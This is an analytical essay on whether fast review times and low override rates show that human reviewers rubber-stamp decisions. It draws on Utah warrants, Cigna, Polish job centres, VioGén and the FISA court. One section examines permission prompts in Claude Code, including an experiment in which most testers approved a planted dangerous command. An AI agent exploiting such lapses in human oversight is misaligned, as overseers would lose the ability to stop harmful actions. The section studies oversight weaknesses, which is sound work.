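Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed similar papers at Chase bank, had tried a more careful answer a month earlier, testifying that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". That isn't what an affidavit of personal knowledge means, though it may well describe how large offices work.

Stephan's testimony is also better evidence than an anonymous interview. He gave it under oath and against his employer's interests, and the transcript in Mother Jones' *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* shows that GMAC had its own representative present. Other people could check parts of it because the signed documents were in court files around the country. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, said his office had confirmed that some defective documents were filed in his state. In National Mortgage Professional's *Attorneys General Continue Attacks on GMAC's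 Robo-Signer*, he complains that Stephan signed thousands of affidavits a month without verifying them or having them properly notarized. Stephan's admissions established the defect, and the monthly volume indicated how many affidavits it might affect.

Ally stopped evictions in 23 states. The testimony did not establish how many of the borrowers owed an amount different from the one in the affidavit.

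### Timestamps from Utah's search warrants

The best measurements are of judges reviewing requests for search warrants. A police officer writes an affidavit explaining what the search is for, and a judge decides whether there is probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. Officers in Utah send nearly all these requests through an online system called e-Warrants. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, Harvard Law Review, 2025) analysed the system's records of 33,465 reviews by 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

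The system records to the second when the officer submitted the request, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. De Figueiredo and colleagues believe that no other state records the time of opening, which is needed to separate the time the judge spent on review from the time the request spent waiting.

An earlier count of Utah warrants shows how much the starting point of the measurement matters. Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018) reports that judges approved about two dozen of more than 8,400 electronic warrants (0.3%) in under a minute. The article's examples measure time from the officer's request, so the count apparently included the time before the judge opened the file. In the Harvard study, which measures time from when the judge opened the file, judges finished 3,684 reviews (11%) in a minute or less. The two counts cover different periods, but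 the difference in starting point is a much more likely explanation for the gap than a change in judges' habits.

The main results are below, in minutes and seconds.

| Outcome | Reviews | Fastest 10% took at most | Median | Mean | Mean without 17 longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 0:57 | 2:50 | 14:23 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 2:33 | 6:54 | 108:48 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn by officer | 1,453 | 0:30 | 6:32 | 64:29 | 38:04 |
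| All | 33,465 | 0:57 | 3:03 | 22:45 | 9:03 |

Judges approved over 93% of requests on first submission and 98% eventually, excluding withdrawn requests. Including withdrawn requests, the figures are 90% and 97%.

The times run from opening the file to deciding, so they include any breaks the judge took, and the longest review lasted 126 days. The Utah data doesn't record what the judge did during that time, so researchers couldn't apply the usual cut-off for long pauses. De Figueiredo and colleagues removed only the 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours and relied mainly on the median, which a few extreme values hardly affect. This was a cautious choice for arguing that the reviews were too fast, since any remaining interruptions make them look longer than they were.

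Some recorded times may be too short. Some judges reported that the software had logged them out in the middle of a review, and the clock may have restarted when they logged back in. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they concede that their version of the data probably wouldn't have contained any. The recorded times also exclude any conversation with the officer before the judge opened the file, though judges told the researchers that these were rare.

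Denials took more than twice as long as approvals. The researchers think that judges expect to approve a request and slow down only if something looks wrong. But judges also have to give a reason for a denial before the recorded time ends, so they may have spent some of the extra four minutes writing it.

#### Did the judges have time to read?

The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had already found that a judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing a search of a massage parlour. The state's court officials replied that a judge who reviews a request very quickly might be looking at a corrected version of one that he or she had already read, or at one of several requests with the same facts.

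De Figueiredo and colleagues tested both explanations. The median time for approvals was 2:50 overall. It was 2:53 when they counted only first submissions, 2:38 when they left out nearly identical affidavits, and 3:11 when they left out drunk-driving warrants, which are short and urgent. So neither explanation accounts for the overall speed, although either could still explain the 26-second review.

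Next, they compared the review times with the length of the affidavits. They could do this only for approved requests, because the state hadn't kept the text of the others. The median affidavit had 979 words. The average adult reads non-fiction at about 238 words per minute and would need a little over four minutes to read it. Judges are probably faster, so the researchers also tried speeds of 350, 450, 550 and 650 words per minute. Even at 650, a substantial share of the reviews were too short for the judge to have read the whole affidavit. They conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved affidavits or didn't read them in full.

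That conclusion seems sound, but affidavits contain standard wording and a description of the officer's career, which an experienced judge can reasonably skip. When the researchers used a language model to pick out the facts of each case, the median length fell to 465 words. An ordinary reader would need just under two minutes for that, well within the median approval time of 2:50. These are separate medians, however, and many reviews were too short for reading even the facts. The model also tended to miss some of the facts, so the true median is probably higher than 465. Still, the typical judge seems to have had time to read the facts, the part that mattered most.

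The researchers also report that judges spent no more time on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They find this striking, but interruptions could explain much of it. A few short affidavits left open for hours could hide a real relationship among the ordinary reviews, because a standard correlation is sensitive to extreme values.

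The medians for different kinds of crime show the opposite pattern. The last column of this table is the median length divided by the median time, which the article does not calculate.

| Type of crime | Median words | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
| Drug | 852 | 2:08 | 399 |
| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
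| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

The vice affidavits were more than twice as long as the motor vehicle ones, and judges spent nearly twice as long on them. The implied reading speed is similar across all six groups. Six groups are not many, the drug group has only 31 warrants, and judges may hurry motor vehicle cases because alcohol disappears from the blood. But the pattern fits judges reading quickly and is hard to reconcile with their ignoring the text. In the researchers' own statistical models, affidavit length was also significantly linked to review time after controlling for other factors.

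#### Comparing the judges with one another

De Figueiredo and colleagues say they don't know how long a proper review should take. They partly address this by comparing judges in the same district, who should receive similar requests over time. In the most extreme cases, the slowest judge took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Twenty judges had a median review time of two minutes or less, and a few had a median of about one minute. Some judges also approved nearly everything while colleagues in their district approved less than 80%. Some officers told the researchers that they held back requests until a more favourable judge came on duty, which weakens the comparison. Even so, the researchers suspect that the judges who approved everything may have treated the review as a formality.

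Outsiders can check much more of this study than of B.'s account or Stephan's estimate. The timestamps came from Utah's Department of Public Safety, and the approved warrants are in a database run by the state's courts, so either institution could repeat the main calculations. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio, a local station, that the study contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods. Nobody can now check whether the judges' denials were right, since the agencies apparently delete denied requests within months.

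In 1980, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds, so fast review is older than electronic warrants. In 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor during a raid on her home. According to press reports cited in the study, the judge who approved the warrant had signed five in twelve minutes, or one every 2 minutes 24 seconds. That is only a little faster than the median approval in Utah. The stronger criticism of the warrant came from people who read the affidavit, which asked for permission to enter without knocking but contained little or no evidence that Taylor or her boyfriend was dangerous or likely to destroy evidence.

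## How fast is too fast when cases differ in difficulty?

De Figueiredo and colleagues didn't know how long a judge should spend reviewing a warrant, and there is no general answer for other kinds of review either. It is easier to work out a minimum time, below which the reviewer can't have read what the job required.

### A reading-time floor

The calculation needs a list of what the reviewer must read, a word count and a reading speed. Suppose a benefits caseworker must read a 300-word summary of each claim. At 238 words a minute, the speed for an average adult in the Utah study, reading one takes 300 ÷ 238 = 1.26 minutes, or about 76 seconds.

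The speed comes from *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019), an analysis of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. This speed is the average for adults reading English non-fiction silently. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words per minute, and people reading English as a second language are slower. Brysbaert argues that the commonly quoted average of 300 is too high. One of the tests behind that figure used primary-school texts, and a similar test with college-level texts gave only 212.

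Brysbaert also describes the work of Carver, a reading researcher who thought people skim a text for ideas and scan it for particular words at different speeds. Brysbaert himself accepts only the distinction between reading and scanning. The table applies all these speeds to the 300-word summary.

| What the reviewer does | Words per minute | Seconds for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Reads, slow end of the usual range | 175 | 103 |
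| Reads, average | 238 | 76 |
| Reads, fast end of the usual range | 300 | 60 |
| Skims (Carver's estimate) | 450 | 40 |
| Scans for particular words (Carver's estimate) | 650 | 28 |
| Goes too fast to understand the text properly | Over 1,000 | Under 18 |

The average reading speed can't show that a reviewer didn't read the summary, because roughly half of all adults read faster. A 70-second review proves nothing, a 40-second review suggests skimming, and nobody could read the summary properly in 10 seconds.

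The floor covers only reading. The caseworker also has to think about the claim, compare it with the rules and enter a decision, so a proper review will normally take longer. Times above the floor are weak evidence of care, since a reviewer can leave the summary open without reading it, or simply wait until any minimum time set by the employer has passed.

### What the reviewer is supposed to check

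A reviewer who only has to compare two codes on a screen may have fewer than ten words to read, so a few seconds are enough. A minimum review time therefore means little until someone has established what the reviewer's task is.

In the cleaner's claim for housing benefit, the software counted a returned tenancy deposit of £400 as income. An agency could describe any of three checks as reviewing the refusal. A caseworker could confirm in a few seconds that the software's total of £1,640 is over the £1,500 limit. Reading the 300-word summary takes about 76 seconds, but the caseworker would still miss the mistake unless the summary mentioned the deposit. The caseworker in the example found it by looking through the bank statement and the other documents, which took seven and a half minutes including the decision.

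One way to define the review task is to start from the errors it should catch. If the software sometimes counts returned deposits as income, the reviewer needs to read the bank statement, where the evidence is. If the only likely error is a mistyped code, reading the two codes may be enough. The task is best defined before anyone has seen the review times, because afterwards the agency has a reason to choose an easy task and its critics a hard one.

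### Three offices with the same average

Even with a settled task, some cases need much more work than others. For example, three offices might each review 100 cases a day, 90 easy and ten hard.

In office A, the reviewer spends five seconds on each of 90 easy cases and ten minutes on each of 10 hard ones, for a mean of (90 × 5 + 10 × 600) ÷ 100 = 64.5 seconds. In office B, the reviewer spends 64.5 seconds on every case. In office C, the reviewer also spends five seconds on 90 cases and ten minutes on each of the other 10, but picks those 10 without regard to difficulty, and only one of them happens to be hard.

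| Office | Mean on easy cases | Mean on hard cases | Mean on all cases | Median on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 s | 600 s | 64.5 s | 5 s |
| B | 64.5 s | 64.5 s | 64.5 s | 64.5 s |
| C | 64.5 s | 64.5 s | 64.5 s | 5 s |

A journalist who had only the overall mean couldn't tell the three offices apart. The median separates office B from the others, but it makes B look like the careful one. If each case has a 300-word summary, an average reader in office B never finishes one, even when the case is hard. The median also doesn't reflect how long office A's ten long reviews took, since it would still be five seconds if each had taken an hour.

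Offices A and C have the same mean and median review times, and a chart of all their times would look the same. But office C spent five seconds each on nine of its ten hard cases. The difference appears only in a comparison of review times by difficulty, so this comparison is more useful than either average.

The measure of difficulty has to be independent of the review time, or the argument becomes circular. It could be the length of the file, the number of missing documents or how close an applicant's income is to the limit. Comparing median review times for easy and hard cases is usually safer than using a correlation, because a few long interruptions can distort a correlation, as they may have done in the Utah warrant data.

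Office A has the best pattern of the three, but it is reassuring only if the cases that look easy are easy. The cleaner's claim would probably have been among the 90, because it looked like a simple refusal on the summary page. A reviewer who slows down only when the summary looks odd will miss errors that the summary doesn't show. Someone would have to review a sample of the five-second cases in full to find out whether they contained such errors.

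### When the recorded time is wrong

All this assumes that the log records the right time for each case, and often it doesn't. With batch sign-off, the software may record the whole time against the first case and nothing against the rest, which makes the median zero. It is better to count the batch as one review and find out what was on the screen.

The reviewer may also be relying on earlier work by a nurse or a clerk. If a nurse spends 20 minutes on a file and a doctor spends four, the doctor's time understates the attention the case received. Whether the 20 minutes should count depends on what the nurse checked and whether the law requires the doctor to do that checking. Neither Stephan nor his team had checked the foreclosure affidavits, so it isn't safe to assume that a colleague has done the work.

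The recorded review time is too short when a caseworker prints the files and reads them on paper, because the log may include the printing but won't include the time spent reading.

Idle screens make measured times too short or too long, depending on the cut-off for long gaps. According to *Comparison of Work Patterns Between Physicians and Advanced Practice Practitioners*, one widely used system for patient records stops counting after five seconds without activity. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* instead counted gaps of up to five minutes as work. A published correction (2022) to the review by Rule and colleagues gives the rule for a rival system made by Cerner, which counts time as active if logged events are less than 45 seconds apart, or if the user makes more than 15 keystrokes, three mouse clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement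 in a minute.

Suppose a caseworker opens the 300-word summary, reads it for 76 seconds without touching anything, and clicks "approve". The five-second rule would record about five seconds of work, and the five-minute rule would record all 76. Cerner's rule would probably record none, because the gap is over 45 seconds and there was almost no activity. Two of the three rules would therefore put this careful reader far below the floor.

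Organisations often get such figures from the software company's dashboard, without seeing the log. Rule and colleagues mention complaints that these companies don't explain their measures and sometimes change them without notice. A sudden drop in review times may therefore come from a software update. The most direct check is to watch people work. For *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, observers recorded when staff began and finished each step of 101 clinic visits, and the researchers compared those times with the log. An auditor could do the same with a few dozen reviews, though people may take more care when someone is watching.

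Experience makes review times harder to interpret, even when they are accurate. A caseworker who has seen 5,000 claims knows where to find the income figure and which paragraphs never change, so a fair minimum review time for that person would not include reading the standard wording. But people also speed up when they stop checking, so a falling average is consistent with either explanation. If the caseworker has become faster at routine claims but still slows down for complicated ones, experience is the more likely explanation.

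### How test researchers detect guessing

Educational researchers have worked on a similar problem for nearly three decades. When a test doesn't count towards a grade, some students answer without properly considering the questions, which researchers call rapid guessing. Computer-based tests record how long each answer took, and researchers try to identify the guesses from those times.

Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, describe the standard approach, which goes back to a 2005 paper by Wise and Kong. The researcher sets a time threshold for each question. An answer that took longer scores 1, and an answer at or below the threshold scores 0. The student's average score is known as response time effort:

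response time effort = answers slower than the threshold ÷ all answers

A student who was slower than the threshold on 34 of 40 questions has a response time effort of 0.85.

The simplest way to set the threshold is to use the same time for every question, but some questions take longer than others. Another way is to plot everyone's times for one question. If some students guessed, the plot often has a small hump of very fast answers and a larger one of slower answers, and the threshold goes in the dip between them. Researchers can find the dip by eye or by fitting a statistical model with two overlapping groups. A third way also uses whether the answers were correct. Students who guess on a question with four options should be right about 25% of the time, so researchers look for the response time above which students start to do better than that.

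None of these is fully reliable, because guesses and real attempts can take the same time. In an earlier study on a vocabulary test, Holopainen and different colleagues compared the thresholds with students' basic reaction times and found that various methods misclassified 8.0% to 16.4% of answers. The 2026 paper tests five methods on computer-generated answers, so the researchers knew which answers were guesses.

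The most useful result for anyone judging reviewers is that a time threshold can miss many guesses even when it rarely flags a real attempt. In one group of simulations, ten in every 100 answers were guesses, and their times overlapped heavily with those of real attempts. The researchers knew which answers were guesses and used this to choose the best possible threshold, but it still missed between five and six of those ten. It wrongly flagged a real attempt less than once in every 200 answers, so about nine in ten answers below the threshold were guesses. In another group, where the guesses were much faster, the best threshold missed only one or two in ten.

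These percentages won't hold for office work. The simulated real attempts typically took under two seconds, and the researchers point out that questions in large school assessments take much longer. But the times for real and rubber-stamp reviews presumably overlap as well. If so, a cautious threshold will catch only the most blatant rubber-stamping, and a reviewer who stays above it may still be approving everything unread.

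The method that uses correct answers set a threshold for guessing in 13.6% of the simulated data sets that contained no guesses. This happened mainly with questions of medium or greater difficulty, and Holopainen and colleagues think the likely cause in a real test would be able students who answer quickly. An office could likewise mistake quick reviews by its best caseworkers for rubber-stamping.

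Setting a separate threshold for each type of case would carry over well from tests to offices, but looking for two humps in the times is riskier. Everybody answers the same question on a test, so two groups of times can't be due to differences in difficulty, as they can in a log of different cases. Office A's times have one hump at five seconds and another at ten minutes, and a threshold between them would label all 90 easy cases as guesses. The method makes sense only within a large group of similar cases. The simulations used at least 500 answers to each question, whereas normally only one person reviews each case.

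The check against correct answers is even harder to transfer. A student who guesses is usually wrong, but a caseworker who approves everything is right whenever the software is. If the software is right in 95% of cases, an auditor can't detect the lack of effort from the caseworker's overall accuracy. The auditor would have to identify the cases where the software was wrong and look at those separately.

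Reviewers may rush for the same reasons students guess on tests. Some students guess because time is running out, some because they don't care about the result, and some because they see at a glance that they can't answer. If an office's fastest approvals come at the end of the day or just before a monthly deadline, workload is a more likely cause than general indifference.

### Cigna's four minutes

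Cigna set its own benchmark for how long reviews take. Its medical directors sign PxDx refusals and also decide on prior authorizations, which are requests to approve an expensive treatment or drug in advance. Nurses look at these requests first and can approve them. They pass the ones they have marked for refusal or are unsure about to the doctors, who therefore review a nurse's recommendation rather than a computer's.

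*A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) examined the monthly dashboards that Cigna shared with more than 70 of its doctors in early 2022. Cigna had given each type of task a "handle time": four minutes for a prior authorization, two to five minutes for most drug requests, and four and a half minutes for a decision about leaving hospital. Four minutes is 200 times the average reported for PxDx, but the tasks are so different that four minutes could still be too short, as doctors complained.

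Dr Debby Day worked at Cigna for more than 15 years and was slower than most of her colleagues. She told the reporters that other medical directors wrote to her, "We can't do these cases in four minutes", at least not if they wanted to do a good job. An average adult can read about 950 words in four minutes. That should be enough time to read a nurse's summary and recommendation, but not many pages of medical records, and it leaves no time to look up a guideline.

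In one case Day said she caught, a nurse recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had injured a hip. In another, a nurse had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's. A doctor who read only the nurse's summary could easily have agreed with either refusal, because the evidence of the mistake was probably elsewhere in the file. Part of Day's complaint was that the nurses' files had got worse, so she could rely on them less while the time allowed stayed short.

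Cigna and Day disagree about what the four minutes meant. The company said it was the average time its medical directors took to reach a decision. Day and others said it was the most they were supposed to take. The dashboard also had a score for each doctor, which Cigna wouldn't explain, so the reporters worked out a formula:

score = (cases of each type × handle time for that type, added up) ÷ hours worked

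The formula gave the exact score for 87% of the doctors and came within one or two percentage points for all but one of the rest. Cigna said that the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate and that the formula might be too, but didn't say what was wrong. A wrong formula would be very unlikely to match so many scores.

In October 2020, Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned that it could dismiss her if she failed. If a doctor did only prior authorizations for eight hours, a score of 100% would take 120 cases at four minutes each, and 70% would take 84 cases at about 5 minutes 43 seconds each. So the target was less strict than four minutes per case, though meetings and training would reduce the time for each one.

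It was also slightly below the median score for medical directors, which fits either account of the four minutes. If the doctors averaged four minutes, they must have spent over a quarter of their time on other work to score around 70%. If they had little other work, they must have taken longer.

Even if Cigna is right that the handle time was an average, it was a poor standard for careful review. An average includes the times of any doctors who approve the nurse's recommendation without checking it. Suppose half the doctors take two minutes and half take six, so the average is four. The slower half will score at most 67%. If they speed up to four minutes under pressure, the new average is three, and they will look slow again. Rucker and Armstrong don't report how often Cigna recalculated its handle times, so it isn't clear whether this happened.

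Cigna told the reporters that it used the dashboard mainly to work out how many doctors it needed, and later added that managers might discuss the figures with a doctor whose numbers were far from the norm. It denied that doctors' pay depended on refusals or handle times. But in a 2019 email, Day's manager told her that raises, bonuses and stock awards depended partly on how many cases she completed. The reporters matched that measure to the dashboard score, which is hard to raise without working faster.

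Cigna also denied that refusing requests saved time. It said approving everything would be far quicker, since a refusal requires a closer look at the medical evidence and a letter. Day and another former medical director said refusing was quicker, because the nurse had already written the refusal and a doctor could paste it in and move on, which people inside Cigna called "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term and wouldn't tolerate the practice. If the former directors are right, the quickest option was whatever the nurse had recommended, which was often refusal in the cases sent to doctors. Cigna could test this by comparing how long doctors took when they followed the nurse's recommendation with how long they took when they didn't.

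Cigna calls Day a "disgruntled former employee", and she did have a grievance. But the reporters independently found two other former medical directors who also said the dashboard rewarded speed, and the emails and a recorded call support much of her account. On the call, her manager also said that nobody was asking her to give up on quality. The evidence includes no measure of whether the slower doctors made better decisions. Day said that she and others had asked their superiors how often patients got medical directors' decisions overturned on appeal, but that nobody would tell them.

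## What have near-zero override rates been used to show?

Critics of automated decisions often cite a very low override rate as proof that the software makes the decision and the employee only signs it. Researchers and campaigners have made this argument about Polish job centres and Spanish police, and the AI company Anthropic has made a similar one about its own customers. The rates may well be accurate, but in all three cases people could influence the result in ways the rates don't measure.

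### Polish job centres

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, according to how easily they were likely to find work. The software calculated a score from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The profile determined what help a person could apply for, and most people in the third could get almost none. They had no right of appeal.

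Counsellors could change the profile that the software assigned, but they did so in only 0.58% of all profilings, according to 2015 labour ministry data cited in Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Still, 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once.

An override rate of 0.58% is compatible with about half of the counsellors having changed a profile. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If every counsellor had profiled 234 people once, that rate would mean about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or between two and three for each counsellor who had made any. So about half of the counsellors knew how to change a profile and had been willing to do it, but most of that half had probably done it only a few times.

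One likely reason counsellors rarely changed profiles is that changing one took more work than accepting it. They had to type a justification only if they made a change, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. The ministry could check these later. Counsellors also had very little time. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, which left about 20 seconds for each required question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. Spending two minutes on a justification would have lengthened a four-minute interview by half. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, which puts the override rate at just under one in 100, gives lack of time as the main reason and adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

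#### Changing the answers instead

Counsellors could also affect the profile by choosing the answers that went into the score. The ministry advised them not to show people the questionnaire or the list of possible answers, supposedly to prevent cheating. Counsellors therefore asked an open question, listened to the reply and ticked the listed answer that seemed closest.

For example, one question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although both came up repeatedly. One counsellor told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that she ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was the lack of an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if it was personal hygiene. Another approach was to ask further questions until the person mentioned a difficulty that was on the list,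 such as poor health. In one office, the researchers also heard that staff made sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the software calculated.

Niklas found that job centres used the tool differently. Many clerks treated the computer's result as final, others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who adjusted it by ticking different answers would not have had to justify the change, and the ministry's data would have counted the case as an agreement. Nobody knows how often clerks did this. It must have been hard at first, because the ministry kept the scoring rules secret until it lost a court case over them in 2016.

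The 0.58% figure is therefore good evidence that counsellors rarely rejected a profile they had seen, but it does little to show that they thought the profiles were right. In the government's own evaluation, which AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Staff can accept a result as correct and still find it useless, but those answers are hard to read as an endorsement.

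The ministry had promoted the tool as an objective replacement for the subjective judgments of job centre staff. It wanted more uniform decisions, so it may have seen a low override rate as a success, even though counsellors officially had the final say. The government decided to abolish the tool by December 2019 for a different reason, a 2018 ruling by Poland's Constitutional Court that parliament should have specified in law what data the tool could use.

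### Spain's VioGén

VioGén is the system that Spanish police use to estimate how likely a woman is to suffer further violence from a partner or former partner whom she has reported. An officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or not present. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels: unappreciated, low, medium, high or extreme. Police protection depends on the level, ranging from occasional discreet checks on the woman at the lowest to an alarm button at the highest.

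Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* reports that officers keep the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, concludes that the police are leaving the decision to the software. The figure probably comes from a 2014 study, to which AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the same 95%. Eticas decided to carry out its audit seven years later, and officers may have become more or less willing to change the automatic result since the study.

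Both organisations say that officers can raise the level, and neither mentions lowering it. The Basque police have a separate tool, and AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that officers there can raise its assessment but never reduce it. Preventing reductions is a sensible precaution, since a level that is too low can leave a woman without protection, but it makes the agreement rate harder to interpret. Suppose the software assesses 100 women, and the officers think the level is too low for 10 of them and too high for 20. If the officers can only raise levels, they will change 10 and leave the other 20 unchanged. The log will show 90% agreement, although the officers agreed with the software about only 70 women.

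An overall rate also mixes cases where a change would matter a great deal with cases where it would matter little. According to Eticas, 45% of cases are at the lowest level. How often officers raised those cases would be more useful to know, because missing a danger there has the worst consequences.

As in Poland, the person who reviews the score also supplies most of the information behind it. Women are often in shock when they answer the questions, and over 80% of those whom Eticas interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. If an officer misunderstands an answer and marks a threat as not present, the software will calculate too low a risk level, and the same officer then has to notice that it is wrong. An officer who is worried about a woman could also mark a doubtful indicator as present, which would raise the level without an override.

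Eticas adds that between 2003 and 2021, 71 women were killed after filing a report without receiving a risk level that entitled them to police protection. Those deaths are a good reason to find out how VioGén works, but they can't show how many overrides officers should have made. The count begins four years before VioGén's launch in 2007, and it doesn't show what officers knew when they accepted the risk level.

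The official responses haven't settled the matter. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has been in charge of VioGén since its early days, told AlgorithmWatch that it used a "simple algorithm" giving more weight to the factors research had linked most closely to repeat violence, but he declined to disclose the formula. Eticas says it has repeatedly offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit since 2018, and that the ministry welcomed the idea but did nothing. A New York Times investigation, which appeared in Malaysia as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reports that the government has not released comprehensive data on the system's effectiveness and has refused an outside audit. To judge whether 5% was too few changes, an auditor would at least need to know what happened to the women whose risk level officers left unchanged.

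Eticas recommends that officers attach a written justification to the VioGén score as an additional professional opinion. Poland required a justification only when counsellors changed the system's result, which gave them a reason not to change it. If officers had to justify every score, agreeing would take about as much work as disagreeing. Some would probably paste in the same sentence each time, but an auditor could at least see the repetition.

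### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for a user. By default, it asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, but doesn't give the number of prompts or the period they cover. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%, a difference Anthropic doesn't explain.

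In this case, the claim that people rubber-stamp the system's output comes from Anthropic, the company that runs it. Anthropic has an interest in the claim because both posts promote auto mode, a feature in which another AI model checks the commands instead of the user. Anthropic concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and a user who read every one of those carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

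Before starting a task, Claude Code can present a plan of what it intends to do. The August post reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual commands, so users as a group don't click "yes" to everything. Someone who has rejected one plan and accepted a better one has already made the important decision, and most of the commands that follow will carry it out. Users may therefore do some of their checking before the first permission prompt appears.

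Users can also check the work afterwards. Programmers normally keep their code in a version control system, which stores earlier versions of each file so that they can inspect and undo changes. Anthropic relies on this in auto mode, which lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without any check on individual edits. At Adobe, which uses auto mode, engineers review the finished changes.

#### More approvals and more interruptions

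Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looks at a third possibility, that users watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

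Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical and notes that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left more than 90% of turns alone.

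Anthropic had Claude categorize a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was correcting Claude or giving it missing technical information. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. So perhaps a third of interruptions clearly involved the kind of checking that would replace a permission prompt. Some of the increase may also have occurred because people who didn't like working this way presumably stopped before they reached 750 sessions.

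The approval rate leaves out the users who supervise Claude least. A session with all permission prompts switched off produces no approvals or rejections, and according to the August post, 25% of interactive sessions start that way. Many users have also told Claude Code to stop asking about certain commands. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still saw, so it can't show how many of Claude's actions anyone reviewed.

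#### What happened when the command was dangerous

Anthropic also ran an experiment, which is much better evidence than the approval rate. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, in each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing harmful could happen. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts.

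The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Even if real users did three times as well, they would still miss most of the dangerous commands.

This makes the idea that checking has moved elsewhere less reassuring. Rejecting a bad plan doesn't help if the dangerous command was never in the plan. Interrupting Claude can stop a long series of bad edits, but probably not a deletion that takes a second, and reviewing the finished code comes too late for a password that Claude has already sent to an outside website. For mistakes like these, the permission prompt was the last chance to stop the command, and most testers let it through.

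### The surveillance court that approves 99%

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, such as wiretaps on suspected foreign agents. Its judges review applications from government lawyers rather than recommendations from software. Official statistics show that the court approves over 99% of applications, and critics have called it a rubber stamp, too.

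The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton (2013), answered in two letters to Congress. He explained that the statistics count only final applications, and that much of the review takes place before one exists:

1. Government lawyers normally send the court a draft at least seven days before they want a decision.
2. A lawyer on the court's staff reads the draft, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge that points out any weaknesses.
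3. The judge reads both and forms a preliminary view. The judge may be ready to approve the application, or may want more information, conditions or a hearing.
4. The court's staff tell the government what the judge thinks. The government can then add information, change the application, ask for a hearing, go ahead without changes or give up.
5. If the government files a final application, the judge rules on it, and the case enters the statistics.

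Walton reported that from July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted to it. The changes were to the information in the application or to the powers the court granted, and did not include corrections of typing errors.

Suppose the government sends the court 100 drafts. It drops four after learning that the judge won't approve them, changes 24 in response to the judge's concerns, and leaves the other 72 unchanged. The judge then approves all 96 final applications. The approval rate is 100%, although the court's review affected 28 of the 100 drafts.

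The same thing can happen in a benefits office. If the caseworker who handled the cleaner's claim had corrected the income figure and rerun the software instead of overriding the refusal, the software would have recommended payment and the caseworker would have accepted. A log that kept only the last recommendation would show an agreement, even though the caseworker had done what a reviewer is supposed to do. The Utah warrant records are better in this respect because they include first submissions.

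#### How much the 24.4% proves

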